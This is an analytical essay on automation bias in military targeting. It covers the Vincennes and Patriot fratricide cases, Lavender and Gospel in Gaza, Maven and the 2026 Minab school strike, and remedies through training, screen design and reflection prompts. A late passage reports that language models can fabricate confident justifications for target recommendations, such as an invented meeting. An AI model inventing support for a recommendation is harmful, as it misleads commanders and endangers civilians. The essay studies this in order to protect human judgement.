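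The crew had few other ways to discover the mistake. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry lists this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, as a contributory factor. According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile.

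Patriot crews were also trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had practised recognising general types of threat rather than false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement.

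Less is public about the F/A-18, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all took his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Agreement between the three stations adds little confirmation if they shared the same faulty track or classification rules. The published summary does not explain the misidentification, but it does state that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, so the crew may not have simply been obeying the machine.

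Besides its automatic mode, Patriot has a semi-automatic one, in which it identifies and ranks threats but a person must order each shot. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found the operating protocol had been "largely automatic", MIT Technology Review reported. According to SpaceNews, the board also thought operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets.

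Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have prevented those mistakes. The person approving the shot needs a reason and a means to doubt the symbol.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18%. This is consistent with two aircraft among eleven engagements, since the Defense Science Board credited Patriot with hitting eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. The share was high mainly because many friendly aircraft were in the air and Iraq fired few missiles, so even rare misclassifications could make up a large part of what the batteries shot at. Similarly, where few people carry rifles, rare errors could make up a large part of the gunner's "rifle" labels.

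### Which explanations do the records support?

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the *Vincennes* crew had reported things that the tapes contradict. They mainly blamed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. The crew had reason to expect an attack because Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the *Stark*, the year before. The false reports also all suggested a fighter speeding up and diving, whereas random errors would probably have included some that suggested an airliner. But the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and someone who simply confused range with altitude would also have reported a descent. Expectation better explains why nobody corrected that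 report than why it was made.

Expectation may have worked differently on the Patriot crew. They were watching for missiles, and their battery had shot one down the day before, according to FlightGlobal. But their screen already showed a missile, so they didn't have to misread it. Other Patriot units had reason to distrust the missile symbols on their screens. A 2004 article in the AI Incident Database quotes a journalist who was in a command post when a manufacturer's technician ran in shouting at the operators not to shoot. The screens there had been showing missiles that did not exist and labelling American aircraft as missiles. The article does not establish whether the crew that shot down the Tornado knew about these errors.

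There is good evidence that attention narrowed aboard the *Vincennes*, though it is mostly testimony. Rogers considered the gunboats the more immediate danger and kept his own display on them. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and loose equipment to the floor. FlightGlobal reports that the Patriot crew had up to 50 tracks to monitor, but the inquiry's summary does not attribute the error to divided attention.

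The tapes show workload more directly. In the last two minutes, the operator trying to get a radar to guide the missiles pressed the request button more than 20 times. The system rejected the requests because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not finished authorising the engagement. The coordinator kept pressing "engage" while the system prompted him to select a weapon. Stress could explain this, but he was also new to the post and had qualified only through on-the-job training. An experienced officer might have managed the same workload without trouble.

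Both crews believed that delay could kill them. Rogers's missiles became less effective against targets within about 10 miles, and Iranian aircraft could carry missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. He still held fire at 20 miles, which gave his team more than a minute longer. The extra time didn't help because nobody with authority used it to check the altitude. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer was likely to reclassify it as its flight path changed. Waiting therefore helps only if better information arrives and somebody looks at it.

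On the *Vincennes*, seniors deferred to juniors, and the records give less support to the idea that juniors deferred to rank. The coordinator who reported the descent, a petty officer, seems to have taken the lead because he thought the officer in charge of air defence was weak. Rogers's air-warfare adviser accepted the coordinator's reports without looking at the read-out in front of him. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers acknowledged him with a raised hand, and the engagement continued. Rank may have kept that officer from insisting, but the investigation does not establish this.

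The reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered any warning and could have attacked even from 13,000 feet. If Crowe was right, correct altitude data might not have saved the airliner, and treating it as an enemy from take-off did more harm.

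Both investigations were internal to the military, which had an interest in finding that its crews had behaved reasonably. Looking only at accidents also leaves out the times when a stressed operator caught the machine's mistake and nothing happened. These cases show how pressure can distort reliance on a machine, but not how often it does.

### What experiments can add

None of the five experiments described earlier isolated the effect of time pressure or fatigue, for example by giving some people less time than others, or tiring some of them, and comparing how they used the same advice. The evidence on higher stakes was mixed. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that time limits, workload and stress can worsen automation bias or reduce it, depending on the task.

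Relying more on a tool under pressure isn't always a mistake, as the earlier formula for team accuracy shows. In an invented example, a soldier is right 80% of the time when he can look carefully but only 60% when he must hurry, while the tool is right 90% of the time.

| Hurried soldier | Tool right 90% of the time | Tool right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays cautious: accepts 55% of the corrections he needs and 10% of wrong advice | 79.2% | 70.8% |
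| Defers readily: accepts 90% of the corrections he needs and 50% of wrong advice | 89.4% | 69.6% |

Time pressure worsens a soldier's judgement but not the tool's accuracy, so he should defer more when the tool is good. He gains nothing by deferring to a poor tool. An experiment on time pressure therefore has to vary the accuracy of the advice as well, and check whether people notice when it gets worse.

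The Tornado case belongs in the right-hand column. An unanswered IFF query and an aircraft descending towards the crew hurried their decision and also caused the computer's error.

### How far air defence resembles the gunner's screen

The gunner with a labelled screen has a large advantage over these crews because he can see the person he may shoot. The operators on the *Vincennes* could not identify aircraft by sight or tell a large one from a small one by its radar return. If the software labels a camera "rifle", the gunner can look at what the person is holding. His label also identifies only an object, while the Patriot symbol marked a target as a weapon already on its way.

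In other ways the soldier is worse off than the Patriot crew. He has no large team around him, and he may have less than the crew's one minute to decide about a person at close range. Seeing the figure also doesn't guarantee a better decision, since the Australian cadets shot most of the people holding cameras.

The soldier is most like the Patriot crew when the picture is poor. At dusk the figure is a blur, the label is the clearest thing on the screen, and his training has told him to act fast. A category that is too broad, such as "rifle" for any long thin object, would then do the same damage as the rules that misclassified a Tornado as a missile. A commander at headquarters is more like Rogers. He hears "fighter" or "militant" from staff he trusts, and the number or record that could correct them is on a screen he doesn't normally read.

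In both settings, a failure to respond to a warning can be mistaken for a sign of hostility. Rogers counted the airliner's silence against it, but the investigators thought its pilots were probably not listening to the emergency frequency because they were busy with take-off and talking to air traffic controllers. Some of the warnings were also addressed to an "Iranian F-14", so the pilots would have had little reason to think those were meant for them. Similarly, a man who keeps walking towards the patrol after a shouted warning may not have heard it, or may not know that he is the person the soldiers believe has a rifle.

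## What happens to judgement when machines produce targets at scale

The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot battery were short of time because they thought an aircraft or missile was about to hit them. Headquarters staff in two recent wars were usually in no such danger, but they had long lists of proposed targets and orders to get through them quickly. The wars are Israel's campaign in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American and Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The public evidence on both is incomplete, and Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that outsiders without privileged access struggle to establish what a program contributed to a particular attack.

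### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Gospel lists buildings and other structures as possible targets, and Lavender reportedly lists people. The Israeli military has acknowledged using Gospel and said in November 2023 that the system helped produce targets at a fast pace. Most public information about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 and Local Call, which relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

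According to those officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, though the total varied with the cutoff score the army set. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were linked to the armed groups. After that, the officers said, they could act on Lavender's choice without examining the raw intelligence behind it.

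If the 10% error rate had held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been listed by mistake. That figure is only a rough guide, because lowering the qualifying score to get more names usually adds more wrong ones too. The reported mistakes included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of fighters and people who shared a fighter's name. The reported 20-second check that a target was a man could detect that a fighter's wife was using his phone, but not that his brother was using it.

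The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Defenders of Israeli procedure describe a "target room" in which lawyers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise proposed targets before a commander decides.

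Both accounts could be partly true. Staff may have spent hours reviewing a tower block and seconds reviewing a junior fighter's name. Neither the rule that analysts must check targets nor the accounts of a few unnamed officers can establish how long checks typically took across the army. Records of review times and rejections would help settle the question, but the Israeli military has not published any.

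Later reporting focused more on the orders that commanders gave. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The officers who spoke to +972 and Local Call had described a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilians when the target was a junior fighter. Under a limit of 20, a force could kill 2,000 civilians in 100 strikes without breaking its orders, even if the software identified every target correctly.

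Critics who look only for rubber-stamping may therefore overlook the decision that caused the most deaths. But the software and the limits also make each other more dangerous, because a permissive limit does far more harm when analysts have a list of thousands than when they find two fighters a week.

### What fits into 20 seconds

Suppose a program nominates 50 targets a day. At 20 minutes each, a full review takes about 17 hours of work, which three analysts on eight-hour shifts could manage. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish in about 17 minutes. The times for each check in this table are invented, but they illustrate which checks are lost as the review gets shorter.

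| Check | Time for one target | Time for 50 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Read the nomination | 1 minute | 50 minutes |
| Open the original records and see how old they are | 3 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Compare them with a recent image | 4 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Look for a source that does not depend on the program | 5 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Find out who lives or works nearby | 4 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
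| Consider waiting or using another weapon, and record the reasons | 3 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Total | 20 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |

A reviewer with 20 seconds can't finish the first row. He can glance at a name, listen to a few words of a recording or confirm that the coordinates match the address. He has no time to look for a reason to refuse, so he can reject almost no nominations except those that are obviously wrong.

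Suppose that 10% of the nominations are wrong, that a full review catches 80% of the wrong ones and that the quick look catches 5%. Of the five wrong nominations on an average day, reviewers would approve about one after a full review and nearly all five after a quick look. Over 30 days, they would wrongly approve 30 nominations with full reviews and about 143 with quick looks.

Careful review doesn't remove the effect of scale, however. Human analysts who find 100 targets a year, with the same error rate and the same full review, would approve two wrong ones. The program with the full review would approve about 365 wrong targets a year. Each nomination gets the same scrutiny, but the program produces more than 180 times as many. An army that wants to keep the number of wrongful strikes constant must improve its checks as its list grows, but the pressure to use the whole list usually weakens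 them.

### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. In *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, Fadel and Bowman (2026) reported for NPR that the United States and Israel had together carried out about 17,000 airstrikes by late August 2026.

The American headquarters tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff with tasks from choosing targets to directing forces. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest public account of how staff used it. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran,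 Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, according to people involved in an internal Pentagon review.

A commentary in War on the Rocks describes Maven as running Claude, the AI model whose maker was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its use. It says the two together helped to generate and prioritise targets. This claim is about the campaign in general and does not establish which targets Claude helped to choose. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has played down AI's part in developing targets.

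The same commentary divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. But 86 seconds is the average gap between strikes, and a staff can review many targets at once. If 100 reviewers had been on duty at all times during those 24 hours, each target could have had 2.4 hours of one person's attention. Planners had also identified some of the sites long before the war. The number of strikes alone therefore can't show that anyone rushed a decision.

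The officials who spoke to Bloomberg gave better evidence of haste. They blamed the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Software that drafts a target list in minutes could give staff more time to check it. In this case the leadership wanted more targets sooner, so the military seems to have used at least some of the time Maven saved to move faster.

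### The school in Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Bloomberg. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN story published by KSL.

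The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it had been walled off from the base and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. In 2019 an American analyst logged changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main database planners use for targeting. That database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that ran the neighbouring base.

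US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created its target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to CNN's sources. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day.

Nobody caught the mistake during the later stages of review. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials couldn't explain why personnel expected this. If their account is right, missing the mistake was an error of omission.

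Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This reply is compatible with the officials' account, because a program can do everything its contract requires while its users rely on it for a check it was never meant to make. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for facts that would rule it out, and that the function had already caught some anomalies.

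The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said the military bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before using it. If senior staff knew the records might be years out of date, a mistaken belief about Maven can explain only part of what went wrong.

The evidence for each step varies a good deal:

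| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The school was visibly separate from the base | Commercial satellite images |
| Central Command relied on outdated intelligence | Unnamed officials and sources, in several reports from March onwards |
| Some staff expected Maven to catch stale records | Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon investigation |
| Maven malfunctioned | Not publicly established, and Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
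| Claude helped to select the school | Not publicly established |

AI reportedly played a role in the disaster, but no published official finding confirms this. Even on the officials' account, the school had been misclassified as a barracks before the record reached Maven, and an older planning system could have passed the same error to the same missile crew. The more plausible criticism is that Maven moved a bad record quickly through a process in which several people assumed that something else had checked it.

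The check that might have saved the school would not have taken much work. At the invented rate of four minutes to compare a record with a recent image, checking 1,000 targets would take about 67 hours, or one day's work for nine analysts. Even if a proper comparison took half an hour, about 63 analysts could check them all in a day. A command that planned to hit 1,000 targets could probably have found that many analysts, and it could have had them start with the oldest records.

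Pentagon investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN reporting carried by KEYT. An official said the delay since then was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. By early December, after the elections, no release had come to light. The House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill both contain provisions intended to force the report out. The House version would require the Pentagon to give it to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion.

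The most recent published official finding is from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Reasonable grounds is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the finding leaves open which individuals, if any, are responsible. Because the finding concerns the failure to verify, it doesn't depend on whether software contributed.

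### Missing reviewers and missing records

Before 2025, a team of civilian-harm specialists might also have examined the site. The Pentagon had built up these teams after an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians. The specialists watched who went in and out of a building, estimated how many civilians were in the area and considered whether a smaller bomb would do. Their review had become routine, though it was not mandatory. Nobody from these teams looked at the Minab site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because commanders had not included them in the planning.

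All the accounts describe deep cuts, but the exact numbers differ. NPR reported a fall from more than 150 specialists to about two dozen. Bloomberg's sources said that several teams had lost roughly 90% of their people and had fewer than 20 left in total, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. A ProPublica reporter told NPR that Central Command had lost its entire team. She had also seen a poll in which Hegseth's office gave top commanders three options for shrinking or closing the programme, and all the commanders opposed the cuts.

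A Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) report dated 13 May found that the Pentagon had made progress on the programme until early 2025, for instance by setting up a steering committee and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (summarised in Stars and Stripes, 2026). Officials then proposed to eliminate or greatly reduce major parts of it. According to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), meetings stopped, staff left or moved to other work, and some funding ended, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. The inspector general warned that the department might no longer comply with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that reorganisation had caused some of the disruption and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing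 civilian harm.

It is unclear from Bloomberg's account whether the specialists would have saved the school, because a reviewer who trusted the same database might also have approved the site. But someone whose job was to watch the building for a few mornings would have had a good chance of noticing the children. A defence official took the opposite view of the change and called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. The official could be right about some kinds of error, since software can search more records than ten people can, but Minab is a poor example of that protection.

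The military also stopped funding a database that tracked civilian harm, according to inspector general's findings reported by The Intercept (2026). On the date the outlet gives for those findings, the American commander of the war said that his forces had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, which the database could have helped them do. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work.

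To tell whether AI contributed to civilian deaths, investigators would need to know which target nominations came from software, even if they had a complete database of the deaths. Oliverio's coverage of the September congressional hearing describes a limited ability to trace AI's part in civilian harm. Without knowing where nominations came from, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes that began with an AI recommendation and strikes that began with an analyst. Neither the Pentagon nor Maven's critics can therefore use that comparison to defend or condemn the system.

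### When every target is lawful

All the problems so far involve mistakes or neglected checks. Legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky think software could do great harm even if every nomination is right and every officer judges well. Their argument, which Shereshevsky summarises, is theoretical and uses no data from a war.

Shany and Shereshevsky begin by noting that the law of war forbids some attacks and permits others but never obliges a soldier to attack a lawful target. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, sometimes out of mercy or political caution, and often because they couldn't find the targets or didn't have the means to hit them. This left a gap between what the law allowed and what armies did. Shany and Shereshevsky call the value behind this gap the principle of restraint.

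If an army attacks every target it finds, AI decision support can greatly increase destruction without any violation of the law. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human process finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. Suppose that each strike is expected to kill two civilians, and that this is proportionate to the military gain in each case. The human process leads to 200 civilian deaths in a year, while the AI system leads to 3,000 in a month. The officer who approves strike number 1,500 may have thought about it as carefully as the first. But his job is to judge that strike, and the proportionality rule doesn't require him to consider the total deaths from all the strikes.

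In principle, judgements of proportionality should change during a campaign. As an enemy force weakens, killing one more of its junior members usually gains less, so the same two civilian deaths should eventually become excessive. This requires commanders to revise their valuation as the campaign goes on, but a standing limit of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter gives the thousandth fighter the same value as the first.

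When machines produce targets at scale, people also have less time to consider whether a lawful attack is wise. In British targeting doctrine, as the War on the Rocks commentary describes it, a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike lawfully and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The commentary gives the example of an enemy commander responsible for scores of deaths. Striking him would be lawful, but he is holding secret talks with a faction that may want a ceasefire, and killing him would probably end the talks. Somebody has to know about the talks and have time to raise them. With 50 targets a day, the policy question is easier to skip than the legal one, which at least has a place on the form.

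One response that Shany and Shereshevsky explore, and that Shereshevsky describes in detail, is a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that use decision support. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or it could allow civilian harm in these strikes only when the target was of high value. Both versions would stop an army from causing as much civilian harm as the law would otherwise allow in strikes on junior fighters.

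A fixed threshold would only add a prohibition above it, unlike the casualty cutoffs that Dorsey criticises, although some officers might still treat anything below it as permitted. Shereshevsky concedes that someone would have to define "high value", and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its fighters among civilians. An army could also avoid the rule by claiming that an analyst had found the target, and nobody could disprove this without better records. A rule with a high-value exception would not protect the ceasefire talks either, since the commander in that example would fall under the exception.

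The hardest question for the argument is whether armies would destroy less without the software. Shereshevsky raises it himself and considers it open. In a war between bitter enemies, a state without it might put more analysts to work or strike with less information about each target. Air forces flattened whole cities in the Second World War without software to nominate targets. In Iran, the demand for an overwhelming first day came from the political leadership.

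The objection is strongest for armies that would bomb anyway. Taking away the software could even make things worse if those armies kept bombing with poorer information. The objection is weaker for an army that insists on an identified, lawful target for every strike, because a shortage of such targets limits what that army can do. The principle of restraint would then be most at risk in the armed forces that take the law most seriously, so legal compliance may not be enough to protect it.

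### How experiments and field reports can both be right

Reports from Gaza and Iran describe people who relied too much on software. But in an experiment with Israeli personnel, Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no automation bias, and participants trusted software less than they trusted human intelligence officers. These findings do not necessarily contradict the reports.

Part of the answer is that the experiment measured willingness to approve a strike, while the harm in a war also depends on how many strikes people are asked to approve. In the earlier invented example, officers approve 90% of the targets that human analysts propose and 80% of those from a program. If the analysts propose 100 targets a year and the program proposes 50 a day, the officers approve 90 of the analysts' targets and 14,600 of the program's each year. More than 99% of the approved strikes then come from the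 program, even though the officers are more sceptical of its targets.

The army may also have made the decision to trust the software on the officers' behalf. According to +972 and Local Call, it accepted Lavender after checking a sample, and individual officers then worked under that policy. An officer who privately distrusted the list still had to keep up with it, whereas participants in an experiment can refuse a strike without explaining it to anyone. The software can therefore shape the outcome even when the person using it has no bias towards machines.

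The experiments recorded whether people accepted a recommendation. They did not test the kind of reliance involved in the Minab case, in which Central Command staff reportedly relied on a warning that they never received. Someone can be suspicious of a program's recommendations and still assume that it would flag a ten-year-old record.

The field reports also have weaknesses. People who talk to journalists about a targeting system are more likely to have seen something that disturbed them, and reporters investigate a bombed school rather than the hundreds of strikes that hit their intended targets. Unnamed officials may also prefer to blame a contractor's software when their own colleagues failed to update a database. If accurate, these accounts can show that over-reliance happened, but not how common it was.

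An experiment could come closer to the conditions in Gaza or at Central Command by giving officers 50 target nominations in a session, rewarding some officers for the number they approve, and telling some that the software has already passed an accuracy check. A few nominations would rest on old records that the software did not flag. If officers still opened the records and refused the bad targets, the field reports would look more like exceptions. If only the officers who were not rewarded for approvals refused them, the orders officers worked under would be more to blame than their trust in machines.

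## Can training, design and procedure protect judgement?

Armed forces choose the orders, rewards and screens that their people work with, so they can change them. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, thinks that merely putting a human in the loop gives "a false sense of security". But she points out that militaries have unusual power over how their people use machines, through testing, doctrine and training. An army can make its soldiers sit an exam, which a carmaker can't easily require of its customers.

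The right remedy depends on why the user followed a wrong recommendation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak automation bias, in which the user never looks at contrary evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, in which he sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway. Suppose the software labels a person's tripod a rifle. A gunner who fires without looking at the person's hands needs a screen or a habit that makes him look, while one who sees the tripod and fires anyway needs reasons to trust his own eyes over the software. Neither change would help much if his orders allowed him only two seconds to decide. Jovchevski and colleagues regard errors under an impossible workload as wrongful use of the system, not automation bias.

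### Training and qualification

Operators first need to know the tool's error rates, preferably as counts ("45 of every 140 flags are right"), and when those rates stop applying. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different, and users can't always tell that its performance has dropped. A general warning, such as the one Dobos and colleagues gave their cadets, is a poor substitute for error rates, because without them a soldier can't tell how much attention a label deserves.

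*AI for Military Decision Making*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, proposes that operators involved in lethal operations take examinations for an official qualification that fits their role. Their units would be certified regularly and would share performance data with data scientists and testers. Each unit would have a responsible-AI officer, who would record system flaws and user mistakes much as the services already record accidents.

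An exam should include practice with wrong advice and be long enough to distinguish good operators from poor ones. In an invented example, a careful operator follows 10% of wrong labels and a careless one follows 30%.

| Wrong labels in the exam | Errors allowed | Careful operator passes | Careless operator passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 92% | 53% |
| 20 | 3 | 87% | 11% |

The short exam passes more than half of the careless operators. The longer one works much better. The gunner's software mislabels 100 people in 1,000, so a realistic exam with 20 wrong labels needs 200 clips, which take 67 minutes at 20 seconds each. Making half the labels wrong would cut the exam to 13 minutes, but operators would soon learn to distrust every label, which isn't the habit they need in the field. Examiners must also count the correct labels that operators reject, or someone could pass by rejecting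 every label.

Operators may need to qualify again when the software changes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how Boeing added new flight-control software to its 737 Max without explaining it adequately to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. American investigators found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis. If the software were updated monthly, a 67-minute exam after each update would take each operator about 13 hours a year. Commanders would be tempted to skip some exams, so it may be better to require a new one only when tests show that the pattern of errors has changed.

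The evidence that such training works is weaker than the news coverage implies. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* credits West Point's efforts with the cadets' lower rate of automation bias. But the researchers did not assign anyone to training, and the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study, told the outlet only that training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the wider military. To test whether training works, researchers could randomly assign half of a class to practise with wrong labels and the other half to a lecture, then test everyone a month later with an unfamiliar tool.

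Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough to protect judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong suggestions from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, although the less experienced were more likely to follow them. In a 1998 study, more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Training can also instil the wrong habit, as it did when Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

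### What the screen shows

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator experiment in which pilots dealt with an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made that mistake. A later review found that people over-rely on an aid more when it recommends a specific action than when it only supports their analysis, and more when it does not show a confidence level for each case.

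These findings suggest that a screen should describe what the software detected, state how uncertain that description is, and leave out any advice to fire. The software's confidence score can mislead, because it may not reflect how rare rifles are in the area. "Possible rifle, about 1 in 3 correct in this area" is more useful and takes perhaps a second longer to read. Someone has to update that number when the patrol moves to another valley, because an outdated number would mislead as much as the score.

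The gunner could also give his own judgement before the screen shows the label, so that the label can't influence his first impression. Participants in the aircraft experiments answered before they saw any advice, and some still followed it when it was wrong. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so the results can't show how much the order helps.

Answering before seeing the software's output also fails when the person and the software share an assumption. In her Lieber Institute post, Greipl discusses software that looks for threats in the way people walk. The software may flag a civilian whose disability makes him move in a way that the training data did not include. If the gunner also finds the walk suspicious, his independent answer will match the software's and seem to confirm the mistake.

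Adding alerts is the easiest change for a designer but may not help. In 2009, an Air France airliner stalled and crashed into the Atlantic after its autopilot switched off. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the many warnings in quick succession made it very hard for the crew to recognise what was happening. They also describe a Tesla driver who ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel and died in a crash in 2016 while watching a film.

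### Why explanations can help or mislead

An explanation helps a user catch mistakes only if it looks different when the software is wrong. Suppose the software labels a tripod as a rifle. If the screen outlines the part of the picture that produced the label, and the outline runs round three thin legs, the gunner can see the mistake. If the screen instead displays "long object, carried at waist height", which fits a tripod as well as a rifle, the explanation makes the label look more trustworthy without helping the gunner spot the error.

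Jovchevski and colleagues report research in which explanations did not consistently make people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them more likely to. They also cite a 1998 experiment in which 84 college students considered the same reasoning more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system rather than a person.

Fluent language models increase the risk because they can write a convincing justification for almost any recommendation. CSET warns that they can present false information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. For example, if a commander asks why a house is on the target list, the model might produce a clear paragraph citing three phone calls, a courier and a meeting at the house. The calls and the courier might be in the records, but the meeting might never have taken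 place. The paragraph may also fail to describe how the house got onto the list, if a different program nominated it and the language model only wrote the explanation afterwards.

One safeguard is to link every claim to an original record and delete any claim without one. At a minute per record, checking five claims would take five minutes. The links should expose the invented meeting if the reviewer opens them. They would not show what the model left out, such as the fact that the courier delivers to every house in the street.

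Probasco and colleagues are also concerned about the "battle buddy", a single conversational tool that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, suggests plans and sends commands to drones. Its conversational style encourages operators to think of it as a companion, and they are likely to use it for untested tasks. An exam could hardly cover a tool that will attempt any task, though it could cover one with five fixed functions.

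### Software that questions the user

A "reflection machine" asks the user questions about a recommendation before he acts on it. Researchers have developed the idea for doctors who use diagnostic software, and Jovchevski and colleagues want to extend it to military decisions. For a strike on a building, the questions might include "When did anyone last see who uses it?" and "What would you expect to see if it were no longer a barracks?" Answering both properly could take several minutes, mostly because the commander may have to ask someone else.

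Jovchevski and colleagues also recommend "defeaters", signals that give the user a specific reason to doubt the software. Some concern the reliability of the data, such as a warning that a record is ten years old. Others contradict the recommendation, such as a picture of a football pitch inside the supposed barracks. Either kind might have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. After the strike, Palantir reportedly gave Maven a similar function that searches for facts that would rule out a target.

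The case for both tools is mostly philosophical. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that someone who defers to a machine against the evidence can't properly justify the decision to the people it harms. Saying that the system is usually right gives a reason to trust it, but doesn't address the evidence about a particular building. They cite research suggesting that prompts for reflection can strengthen users' critical abilities, but give no figures for how many wrong recommendations the prompts help people catch.

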